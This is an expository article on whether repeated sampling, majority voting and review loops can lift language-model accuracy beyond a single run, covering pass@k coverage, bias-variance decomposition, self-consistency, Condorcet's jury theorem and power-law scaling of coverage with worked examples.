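# Whether repeated sampling and review loops can raise a language model above its capability ceiling

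## What a capability ceiling could mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. A pipeline is software that calls such a model more than once on the same problem and uses the results. It might take a vote among twenty answers, ask the model to criticise its own draft and write a better one, pass the draft to a second model, or run the model's code and feed back the error messages.

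Pipelines that sample repeatedly and review the results often score higher than one call to the same model, but people disagree about what the higher scores mean. Some think a pipeline only removes the chance errors of a single attempt, so the model's own ability is a ceiling the pipeline can't raise. Others think the pipeline as a whole can do things the model can't. Much of this disagreement is about the word "ceiling", which can refer to at least four different quantities. A pipeline can exceed one of them without changing another.

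### Why one prompt gives many answers

At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Above zero, two runs can diverge in the first line and end with different answers, because each token depends on the ones before it.

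A language model's output can still vary at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He prompted the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 distinct versions. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. When He switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

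A single run is one complete attempt, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering, and one run of such a model can contain several candidate answers. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) marked every candidate answer in runs of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The 100 runs that people checked by hand contained 426 candidates, an average of more than four per run. This redrafting and rechecking within a run seems to achieve little. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and the text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens while raising accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

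*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results. Excluding runs in which the first and later solutions were all correct, later solutions corrected a wrong first one in 0.9% to 7.1% of cases and spoiled a correct one in 13.0% to 21.2%. The two papers divide the runs differently and disagree about whether later drafts help on balance. Either way, a reasoning model's single-run score already includes the effect of its internal redrafting, so an external review loop has to improve on that score.

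### Four quantities with one name

Single-run accuracy is the average share of problems that a model solves in one run. Most benchmark tables report it, often as pass@1. It is a low ceiling, since any method that reduces the effect of luck might exceed it.

A model's modal answer to a question is the one it gives most often over many runs. The accuracy of these answers is the share of questions on which the modal answer is right, and the accuracy of a majority vote approaches this share as the number of votes grows.

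Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of k runs is right. If one run solves a given problem with probability p and the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage on one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and coverage on a benchmark is the average of this over its problems. Nobody observes p directly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, therefore draw n runs per problem (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and average

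pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-run subsets with no correct run in them. An obvious shortcut would be to put the observed rate c/n in place of p in the first formula. That comes out too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises: overestimating p adds less coverage than underestimating it by the same amount takes away.

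Coverage is also the score a pipeline would get if an oracle picked a correct run whenever there was one, as Chen and colleagues point out. A real selector, meaning whatever chooses one answer from the pool, can at best match that score. Coverage depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single run and 0.8 with 100, because a large pool benefits from variety.

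A ceiling defined by letting k grow without limit is nearly useless. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *Large Language Monkeys* that, with unlimited runs, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability reaches perfect coverage. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that picking tokens uniformly from the dictionary would also reach it, given an astronomical k. Some answers do have a probability of exactly zero, partly because experimenters often discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out any answer that needs one of them. Both Chen's group and Yue's kept only the likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call problems with no chance of a correct answer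 blind spots and prove that coverage approaches one minus their share as k grows. In practice, a problem is also a blind spot when p is too small to matter at any number of runs that someone would pay for, so a coverage ceiling means little unless k is stated.

The last possible meaning is what the model achieves with outside checks and tools, such as a compiler, a proof checker or a search engine. This ceiling describes the model and its tools combined, and it changes whenever someone adds a tool.

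An experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues shows how far apart these ceilings can be. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks scored by hidden tests. A single run of the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks. Over eight runs, coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, was 79.0%. A selector built from further model calls, without access to the hidden tests, reached 76.4%. The pipeline therefore exceeded the ceiling if the ceiling is the single-run score, but not if it is the coverage.

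### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has four questions. On the first, an easy question, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the second, a misleading question, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. On the third, a long shot, it gives the right answer with probability 0.01 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.99. On the fourth, a blind spot, it gives the right answer with probability zero.

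| Question | One run | Majority vote, in the limit | Coverage at 100 runs | Coverage, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Long shot | 1% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| Blind spot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 22.75% | 25% | about 66% | 75% |

Voting over unlimited runs raises the average score by only 2.25 points. The model now always gets the easy question right, but it always gets the misleading one wrong, which it used to answer correctly three times in ten. Voting removes variance, the part of the error that comes from differences between runs, but leaves bias, the part that remains when the runs are averaged. Coverage looks far better, but someone still has to find the right answer among the runs. On the long shot, 100 runs contain on average one right answer and 99 wrong ones that agree with each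 other.

The example also shows why coverage has to be calculated from each question's probability. Putting the average of 22.75% into the formula gives a coverage of practically 100% at 100 runs, when the actual coverage is about two-thirds.

More runs don't help with the blind spot. Something else has to change, though it may only be the wording of the prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which a better prompt or a small change to the network's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training. A success rate of zero under one prompt doesn't show whether a capability is latent or absent.

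### The argument for a ceiling

The case against pipelines, put as strictly as it will go, has three premises:

1. The weights and the prompt fix a probability distribution over outputs.
2. Repeated runs draw only from that distribution.
3. Whatever selects among the outputs, or revises them, has no information that the model lacks.

Therefore the pipeline cannot do what the model cannot.

The claim that a model's weights and prompt fix its output distribution is nearly true, but serving conditions also matter a little. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that this noise hardly moves token probabilities near 0 or 1 but does shift those between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise carries no information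 about the problem, so a defender of the ceiling can just add serving conditions to the list of things that fix the distribution.

The claim that repeated runs draw only from that distribution is exactly true of repeated sampling but doubtful for review loops. When a model revises, its prompt contains a draft and perhaps a criticism, so it draws from a different distribution than it did the first time. An answer with zero probability given only the question might have a reasonable probability given a partly correct draft. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the loop as a whole still follows from the weights and the original prompt, but the loop has its own success probability, which can't be determined from the single-run figures.

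Even if all the premises are granted, whether the conclusion is true depends on what "cannot" means. If it means "usually fails in one run", the conclusion is false, because voting raises accuracy on the easy question from 60% to near certainty without new information. If it means "gives a wrong answer most often", the conclusion holds for voting but not for a selector good enough to spot the right answer to the misleading question, which appears in three runs out of ten. If it means "never produces the right answer in a feasible number of runs", the conclusion is true almost by definition for every method that only picks from a pool, since the right answer isn't in the pool. Revision might still produce it. Once outside checks and tools are used, the premise about information no longer holds, so the argument doesn't apply.

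The cutoff for "feasible" is a convention, and it affects which problems count as beyond a model. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count a problem as beyond a model when p is below about 0.023. They use the rule of three, which says that after zero successes in n runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, and they set n at 128. By that standard a problem with p = 0.01 is out of reach, even though 128 runs would have a 72% chance of producing at least one right answer.

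Wang and colleagues also show how a model can be unable to do a task even though it can do every part of it. If a problem takes five independent steps and each succeeds with probability 0.3, the whole succeeds with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. A pipeline that could recognise and keep each correct step would not need all five to succeed in a single attempt.

The same choice of threshold lies behind a dispute about training. Yue and colleagues take coverage at large k as the boundary of what a model can reason out. They find that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises single-run accuracy while the untrained base model overtakes at large k, and conclude that the training they tested adds no new reasoning ability. Wang's group sees problems go from practically never solved to reliably solved, and calls that a new capability. Both could be right about their numbers.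 (Lucky guesses don't explain much of the base model's coverage, at least on school mathematics: Yue's group read the reasoning on 25 questions that it rarely solved and found at least one valid chain for 24.)

The premise about information is also ambiguous. A model has no information about who won a village election held after its training ended, and no vote or review will supply it. But a prompt asking for the product of two twenty-digit numbers contains everything the answer depends on, so a run that makes a carrying error has failed to use information it had. Failures in mathematics and much of programming come mostly from too little correct computation, and a second call does provide more. The premise can therefore be true in these areas without setting the kind of limit the argument needs.

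Extra computation doesn't guarantee improvement either. Sunkaraneni and colleagues construct a family of tasks with M possible answers, only one of which is wrong, and the model picks uniformly at random regardless of which one that is. When M is large, nearly every run produces a right answer, but you can't tell from any number of runs which answer is wrong. More runs make it more likely that at least one candidate is right, but recognising a right one takes another signal, which may come from a tool or from the model's own review of the candidates.

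### Comparing at equal cost

A pipeline that makes ten calls uses roughly ten times as much computation as one call, so beating a single run shows only that more computation improves accuracy. An equal-compute comparison tests whether another method would have gained more from the same computation. It gives each method the same budget, usually counted in generated tokens. To test whether reviewing adds something, a review loop should be compared with a plain vote among as many independent runs as its token budget allows. To test whether a small model in a pipeline can replace a large one, the pipeline should be compared with the large model at the same price.

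Whether a smaller model with more attempts beats a larger one can depend on the task. Brown and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, which allowed the smaller model many more attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the 70-billion-parameter model almost always did better on competitive programming. They also compared prices on software repair, using models from 2024. Five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue solved 24.00% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.70% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the DeepSeek figure is coverage, so it assumes a perfect selector that costs nothing.

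Comparing methods by the number of tokens they generate can also be misleading. A token from a large model costs more than one from a small model, and the count leaves out the long drafts that a review loop rereads. Independent runs can also go in parallel, while each revision has to wait for the one before. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report 76.16% at $1.10 per task for a cheaper setting of their GPT-5.4 nano pipeline, compared with a published 76.4% at $1.05 for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. They warn that the comparison is not controlled, because provider settings, caching and budgets differ. If the figures are roughly right, the pipeline roughly matched the stronger model but saved no money.

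## What averaging and voting remove

In the worked example, a majority vote made a correct answer to the easy question almost certain but got the misleading question wrong. The benefit of voting therefore depends on how much of a model's error changes from run to run. The bias-variance decomposition, a standard statistical tool, separates this error (variance) from the error that stays the same (bias).

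### Bias and variance in a fixed model

Textbooks define bias and variance for a kind of model that is trained many times, on different samples of data or from different random starting points. Variance measures how much the predictions vary from one trained model to the next, and bias measures how far the average prediction is from the truth.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run the same trained model at least 30 times on each question. On multiple-choice questions, they also change the solved examples in the prompt. Suppose an accident of training has left the model with a false belief that a retrained copy wouldn't share. The resulting error is variance under the textbook definition, which compares retrained copies, but here it is bias, because this model repeats it in every run. Rerunning the model therefore won't remove it.

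In words, the error of an average run is the error of the averaged answer plus the scatter of the runs around that average:

error = bias² + variance

The group uses several versions of this formula. The easiest to follow is for the Brier score, where the model gives a probability for each option. Call this list of probabilities f, its average over runs f̄, and the correct list y, which has a 1 for the right option and a 0 for every other. Then

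average of ‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences over the options. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

Suppose a model answering a two-option question always puts all its probability on one option, and picks the right one in 60% of runs. A wrong run scores 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 0.8. The averaged list is (0.6, 0.4), so the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and the remaining 0.48 is variance. Averaging E independent runs divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged, so the error becomes 0.32 + 0.48/E.

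Voting is cruder than averaging because it rounds the result to a single answer. The rounding helps here, because with enough runs the vote almost always returns the right option and the error approaches zero. But unlike averaging, voting can make the expected Brier score worse. If the model picks the right option in only 40% of runs, the expected score starts at 1.2, and averaging lowers it towards 0.72 while voting raises it towards 2.

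An appendix to the same paper gives the matching formula for answers that are either right or wrong. The bias is 0 if the modal answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance is the chance that a run gives a different answer from the modal one. Variance adds to the error when the modal answer is right, but subtracts from it when the modal answer is wrong, because a run that gives a different answer might give the right one. For the 40% case, the formula gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is the correct error rate. So removing variance only helps on questions where the modal answer is right.

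### How much of the error is variance

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they collected 320 answers, each with a probability for every option, and averaged them in ensembles of up to 32. For each ensemble size, they compared ten ensembles with no answers in common. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the ensemble size, and the bias did not change.

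Theory predicts exactly this for independent draws, so the experiment mostly confirms that repeated runs of a real model behave like independent draws. It doesn't show what a majority vote would score on GPQA, because the group averaged stated probabilities instead of counting votes.

Their more surprising result is that variance makes up a larger share of the error on questions where the model writes more reasoning before answering. This held for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Harder questions draw longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, they also split the runs on each question at their median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the variance share was substantially higher in the longer half. Splitting software-repair runs by their number of actions gave the same result.

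This suggests that voting can reduce error most on the problems that make a model reason longest. But bias also grew with reasoning length, though more slowly than variance, so the error left after voting is larger on those problems too. A high variance share also doesn't mean that the most common answer is right. If a model spreads its answers over four options and slightly favors a wrong one, its variance is high, but voting will still select the wrong answer.

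The group considers ensembling impractical for agents that take long sequences of actions in the world, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't go back and try the step several more times.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, which leaves less for voting to remove. On the hardest questions, the variance share stayed level or rose with size, although the researchers call this trend noisy. Letting a model reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the model caught some of its own mistakes. A single long run may therefore already remove a little of the error that voting would remove.

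### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency, the best-known voting method for language models, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The prompt contains a few worked examples (eight for arithmetic), which lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The software samples many complete outputs (40 in the main experiments) at a temperature above zero so that they differ. A simple parser then takes the final answer from each output, for instance the first number after "The answer is", and discards the reasoning. The software returns the most frequent answer.

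The idea is that several valid routes often lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, but that of the weaker UL2-20B only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task that asked for the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored 0.0% both with one answer and with the vote, as one would expect of a blind spot.

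The single answer in these comparisons came from the same model at temperature zero, where it takes its most likely token at every step. This produces only one chain of reasoning, but the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. If ten chains with a probability of 6% each reach the right answer, and one chain with a probability of 20% reaches a wrong one, the right answer is three times as likely as the wrong one, even though the most likely chain misses it. The 40 random runs beat the single run because they give a rough estimate of these sums.

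Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to outputs with a higher probability under the model. With a correction for length, this scored 74.1% on GSM8K, practically the same as an unweighted vote. The model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong outputs, so those probabilities didn't help distinguish them. How often each answer came up was the useful information. This bears on the third premise of the argument for a ceiling, that the selector has no information that the model lacks. A vote fits that premise in the sense that everything it uses comes from the model's own distribution, but a single run doesn't reveal that distribution.

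### The limit of a vote

As the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually wins, whether or not it is right. According to *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), when there is one right answer and one wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets more votes approaches 1 if it is the more likely of the two, 0 if it is less likely, and one half if they are equally likely.

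*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves the general result with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms can stray from its expected value. Let δ be the gap in probability between the modal answer and the runner-up. Each run adds 1 to the modal answer's lead over a given rival, subtracts 1 or leaves it unchanged, and on average the lead grows by at least δ per run. The inequality then gives

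chance that the rival catches up after n votes ≤ exp(−nδ²/2)

and adding this up over all the rivals bounds the chance that the vote misses the modal answer. The bound shrinks exponentially with n, so a clear favourite wins quickly. On a whole benchmark, the accuracy of the vote converges on the share of questions whose modal answer is right. No further votes can raise it above that, unless a second model with different mistakes joins in.

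Voting needs many more samples when the two most common answers are close in probability. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimates that identifying the modal answer with 95% confidence takes up to about 4/δ² votes, where δ is the gap between those two probabilities. That is up to about 100 votes for a gap of 20 percentage points and 10,000 for a gap of 2. Most of the benefit comes early, from questions where one answer is clearly the most common, which is why accuracy from voting levels off while coverage keeps rising.

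Some questions need three votes and others need hundreds, so using a fixed number is wasteful. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) sample one answer at a time and stop when they are confident enough that the most common answer so far is the one the model is most likely to give, which can happen after three matching answers. Their statistical model allows for answers that haven't appeared yet, because nobody knows in advance how many different answers a language model might give.

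They also estimated how accurate the vote would be with unlimited samples. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the estimate was 90.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. This means the model's most common answer was wrong on three problems, and taking more samples would only have made the vote more likely to get them wrong.

Sampling a wider range of answers from a model can raise coverage without making voting more accurate. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that any chance of a right answer counts towards coverage, but voting succeeds only if the right answer is the most likely one. Varying the prompts might turn up a rare right answer to one question while causing a wrong answer to overtake the right one on another.

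### Condorcet's theorem, with two answers and with many

The mathematics of voting is much older than language models. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury whose members each reach the right verdict with probability p, independently of one another. With two possible verdicts and an odd number n of jurors, the majority is right with probability

P = the sum of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) over every j greater than n/2

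where C(n, j) again counts the ways to choose j out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the jury grows, and if p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Votes | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% |

Real jurors hear the same lawyers and talk to each other, so their errors are hardly independent. Runs of one model on one question come closer to Condorcet's assumption of independence, since each is a separate draw from the same distribution. But p, the probability of a correct answer, differs from question to question. A model with 60% accuracy on a benchmark of two-option questions might have p = 0.6 on every question, and a majority vote over 101 runs would then raise its accuracy to 97.9%. It might instead always be right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting would not change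 its accuracy.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Komiyama and colleagues give an example of a model that returns four different numbers with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. Suppose the first is right. If there were only two possible answers, a vote among 101 runs would almost always pick the wrong one, as the table shows. Here the wrong runs are split among three answers, so the right answer wins about 97% of the time. Voting is therefore more forgiving on problems with open numerical answers than on yes-or-no questions, as long as the model's errors are spread across different answers. The advantage disappears if most of the wrong runs make the same mistake.

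### Why more votes can lower accuracy

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that voting accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of model calls increases. The study tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, AVeriTeC, which has 500 claims to check and four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000.

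The mixture of questions explains this. The group calls a question easy if the model's most common answer is right and hard if it is wrong. More votes steadily improve results on easy questions and worsen them on hard ones. On one hard claim, for example, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote always got it wrong.

To see how this produces a peak, take a set of two-option questions in which 60% are easy, with p = 0.85, and 40% are hard, with p = 0.4. (The group used these two values of p in one of its simulations.)

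| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 69.7% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2.1% | 60.8% |
| In the limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Accuracy peaks at five votes. Beyond that, extra votes barely improve accuracy on easy questions but keep lowering it on hard ones, and a very large vote is less accurate than a single run.

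Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works with an exact formula for each step. On a question with two options, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [p(1 − p)]^(n + 1) × (2p − 1)

The two new votes can change the result only when the earlier majority was a single vote, and the formula gives the frequency and direction of those changes. The last factor sets the direction, with accuracy rising if p is above one half and falling if it is below. The middle factor determines how long accuracy keeps changing as votes are added. It is largest for p near one half and shrinks fastest for p near 0 or 1, so in large votes nearly all the remaining change comes from questions on which the model is almost evenly split. If it leans slightly toward the wrong answer on most of those, more votes lower accuracy, however well it did on the clearer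 questions.

Liu draws five curves of voting accuracy that all start at a single-run accuracy of 75%. One stays flat, one falls quickly, one rises slowly, one rises and then falls, and one dips before it climbs past its starting point. A developer therefore can't decide whether to vote from the average score of a single run. A small pilot isn't enough to predict the accuracy of large votes either. Seven runs per question are enough to work out the accuracy of votes of up to seven, but Liu proves that two sets of questions can have the same accuracy up to that size and differ beyond it. A developer would need more runs per question to tell them apart, because testing more questions doesn't help.

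Komiyama and colleagues describe declines in accuracy with more votes as exceptions. They found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy kept rising between 10 and 100 votes on all four benchmarks they plotted. This is to be expected if a model is usually right on the questions where it is nearly undecided, or if it has few such questions.

Filtering the answers before counting them can help voting get a hard question right. Chen, Davis and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model first discards the candidates it judges wrong. The vote then converges on the most common remaining answer. For the claim with 34% right and 56% wrong verdicts, a filter that kept 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones would leave 30.6% and 28% of the original verdicts, so the right verdict would win. But a filter that is no better at keeping right answers than wrong ones doesn't help, and with the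 filter they tested, accuracy on AVeriTeC also rose and then fell.

### What voting adds to recent models

The large gains of 2022 came from models that often failed at school arithmetic. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested the same method on two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models and found much smaller gains. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. The full 1.6-point gain used about fifteen times the tokens. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and fell slightly beyond fifteen.

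Loo concludes that self-consistency has become wasteful as a default. The argument about wasted compute is fair for benchmarks like these, but the figures are weak evidence about voting in general. The Flash-Lite tests covered 250 questions, so a difference of 0.4 points is one question. Loo also had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, and that model might have caused the drop in accuracy at high sample counts. Above all, Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 98%, so it could gain at most 2 points. It gained 1.6 with fifteen samples, which removed four-fifths of its remaining errors.

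Combining runs can still add a lot where a recent model's answers are less certain. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied facts that a model can recall in one language but often gets wrong in another. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, partly on questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. Answers in other languages mostly scattered around the answer the model gave in the original language. They would have been systematically off if the model could only access the knowledge in the original language. The researchers estimate that answers scattered in this way for 90% to 95% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Simple ways of combining several responses raised cross-language transfer scores by up to 12 points.

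One of their examples also shows why setting the temperature to zero does not replace voting. Asked what year the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers that averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years, at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it answered 1986 every time. The lower temperature removed the variance but added bias, since the repeated answer was six years too early.

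Small models also still gain on mathematics. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) used a method close to voting to select among samples from two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. On MATH-500 this beat a random pick by up to 17 points, about ten times what Gemini 2.5 Pro gained on the same benchmark. Gains were smaller with larger models, which have less room to improve. The benefit of voting seems to depend more on whether the questions are difficult for a model than on how recent the model is.

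Developers can also avoid much of the sampling by stopping once the answers agree. Loo cites a method by Aggarwal and colleagues that does this, and it cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 while accuracy fell by less than 0.1%.

### When answers can't be counted

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two conditions for voting to work: matching answers can be grouped and counted, and each run is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer. Essays fail the first condition because no two are the same. Most programs and summaries fail it too, since they differ from one another even when they are equally good.

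One replacement, Universal Self-Consistency, gives a language model all the candidates and has it pick the one most consistent with the rest. Another, self-certainty, scores each candidate by the model's confidence in its tokens. Ontalvilla's group proposes a third, which still relies on counting. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm then clusters the outputs whose lists are close together, and the method returns the output nearest the centre of the largest cluster.

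Ontalvilla and colleagues compared the three methods with up to 256 samples per problem. Their own method beat a random pick by up to 4 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and by about 1 point on a word-overlap score for news summaries. Universal Self-Consistency often got worse as the number of samples grew, losing about 2 points on HumanEval with Llama. It can also compare only as many samples as fit into the model's input. Self-certainty was competitive on several tasks, but with Llama on MATH-500 it lost about 4 points between 16 and 256 samples.

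The gains on programs and summaries were modest, and those on programs varied widely between models. Grouping similar outputs has the same weakness as an ordinary vote, because it finds the most typical output but cannot check whether it is right. If most drafts of a program are based on the same misreading of the task, the most typical draft will be too.

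## What many attempts can reach

A vote will almost never select a solution that the model finds once in a thousand runs, but a test suite or proof checker could still identify it among the samples. How much a pipeline can gain this way depends on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues measured coverage by having the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 attempt every problem in four sets 10,000 times. Two sets were mathematics problems with short answers, 128 from GSM8K and 128 from the harder MATH. A third had 130 problems that call for a formal proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. The fourth, CodeContests, came from programming competitions. All runs used the same prompt and had no access to the others, so only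 the temperature setting made them vary.

The fifth set was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues that a change to a single file can fix. Each attempt was a whole session in which the model used tools to search and edit the code. Because these sessions are expensive, the group stopped at 250 attempts per issue. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

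An issue counted as solved if the attempt passed the software's own tests, some of which were unreliable. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests could give different results when run again on the same code, so making 250 attempts raised the chance of a lucky pass. Leaving those issues out gave similar results.

Very weak models showed some of the steepest gains. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on MATH with one run to 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. But all eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 runs per problem. The researchers suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training. Whatever the cause, Pythia can't in practice solve these problems through repeated sampling.

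Most of the coverage on mathematics was unusable because no checker was available. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 runs to 98.44% at 10,000. The group tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model (a network trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

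Newer models have since beaten the 2024 software results in a single attempt. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, scored 67% on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough because the 2024 results used a different selection of tasks from the same benchmark, but with newer training, one attempt seems to achieve what used to take hundreds. The shape of the coverage curve has held up better than the 2024 scores.

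### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks they could describe coverage c after k runs by

log c ≈ a k^b

where a and b are constants fitted to each curve, both negative when coverage rises towards 100%. Once coverage is high, −log c is nearly the same as the share of problems still unsolved. The formula then says that multiplying the number of runs by some factor always divides the unsolved share by the same amount, which makes it a power law. The fit was imperfect, and worst on the Lean problems.

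This is odd because the chance that all k runs fail on a single problem with success rate p is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the Pythia runs from the earlier study. The failure rate fell exponentially on each of the 128 MATH problems, but the average over those problems followed a power law.

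The explanation lies in how p, the chance of solving a problem in one run, varies from problem to problem. After k runs, the model has almost certainly solved any problem with p well above 1/k, and has probably not solved one with p well below 1/k. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. How quickly it falls as k grows depends on how many problems have p close to zero.

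A Beta distribution makes this exact. It spreads p between 0 and 1 with a density proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The number α controls the crowding near zero: the smaller it is, the more problems have a tiny p. To get the unsolved share, average (1 − p)^k over this density. The extra factor just adds k to the exponent of (1 − p), so the result is another integral of the same kind:

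unsolved share after k runs = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B, the beta function, is the integral of p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) from 0 to 1. For large k this ratio approaches

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The exponent of the power law is therefore α. In the simplest case, α = β = 1, every value of p is equally common and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

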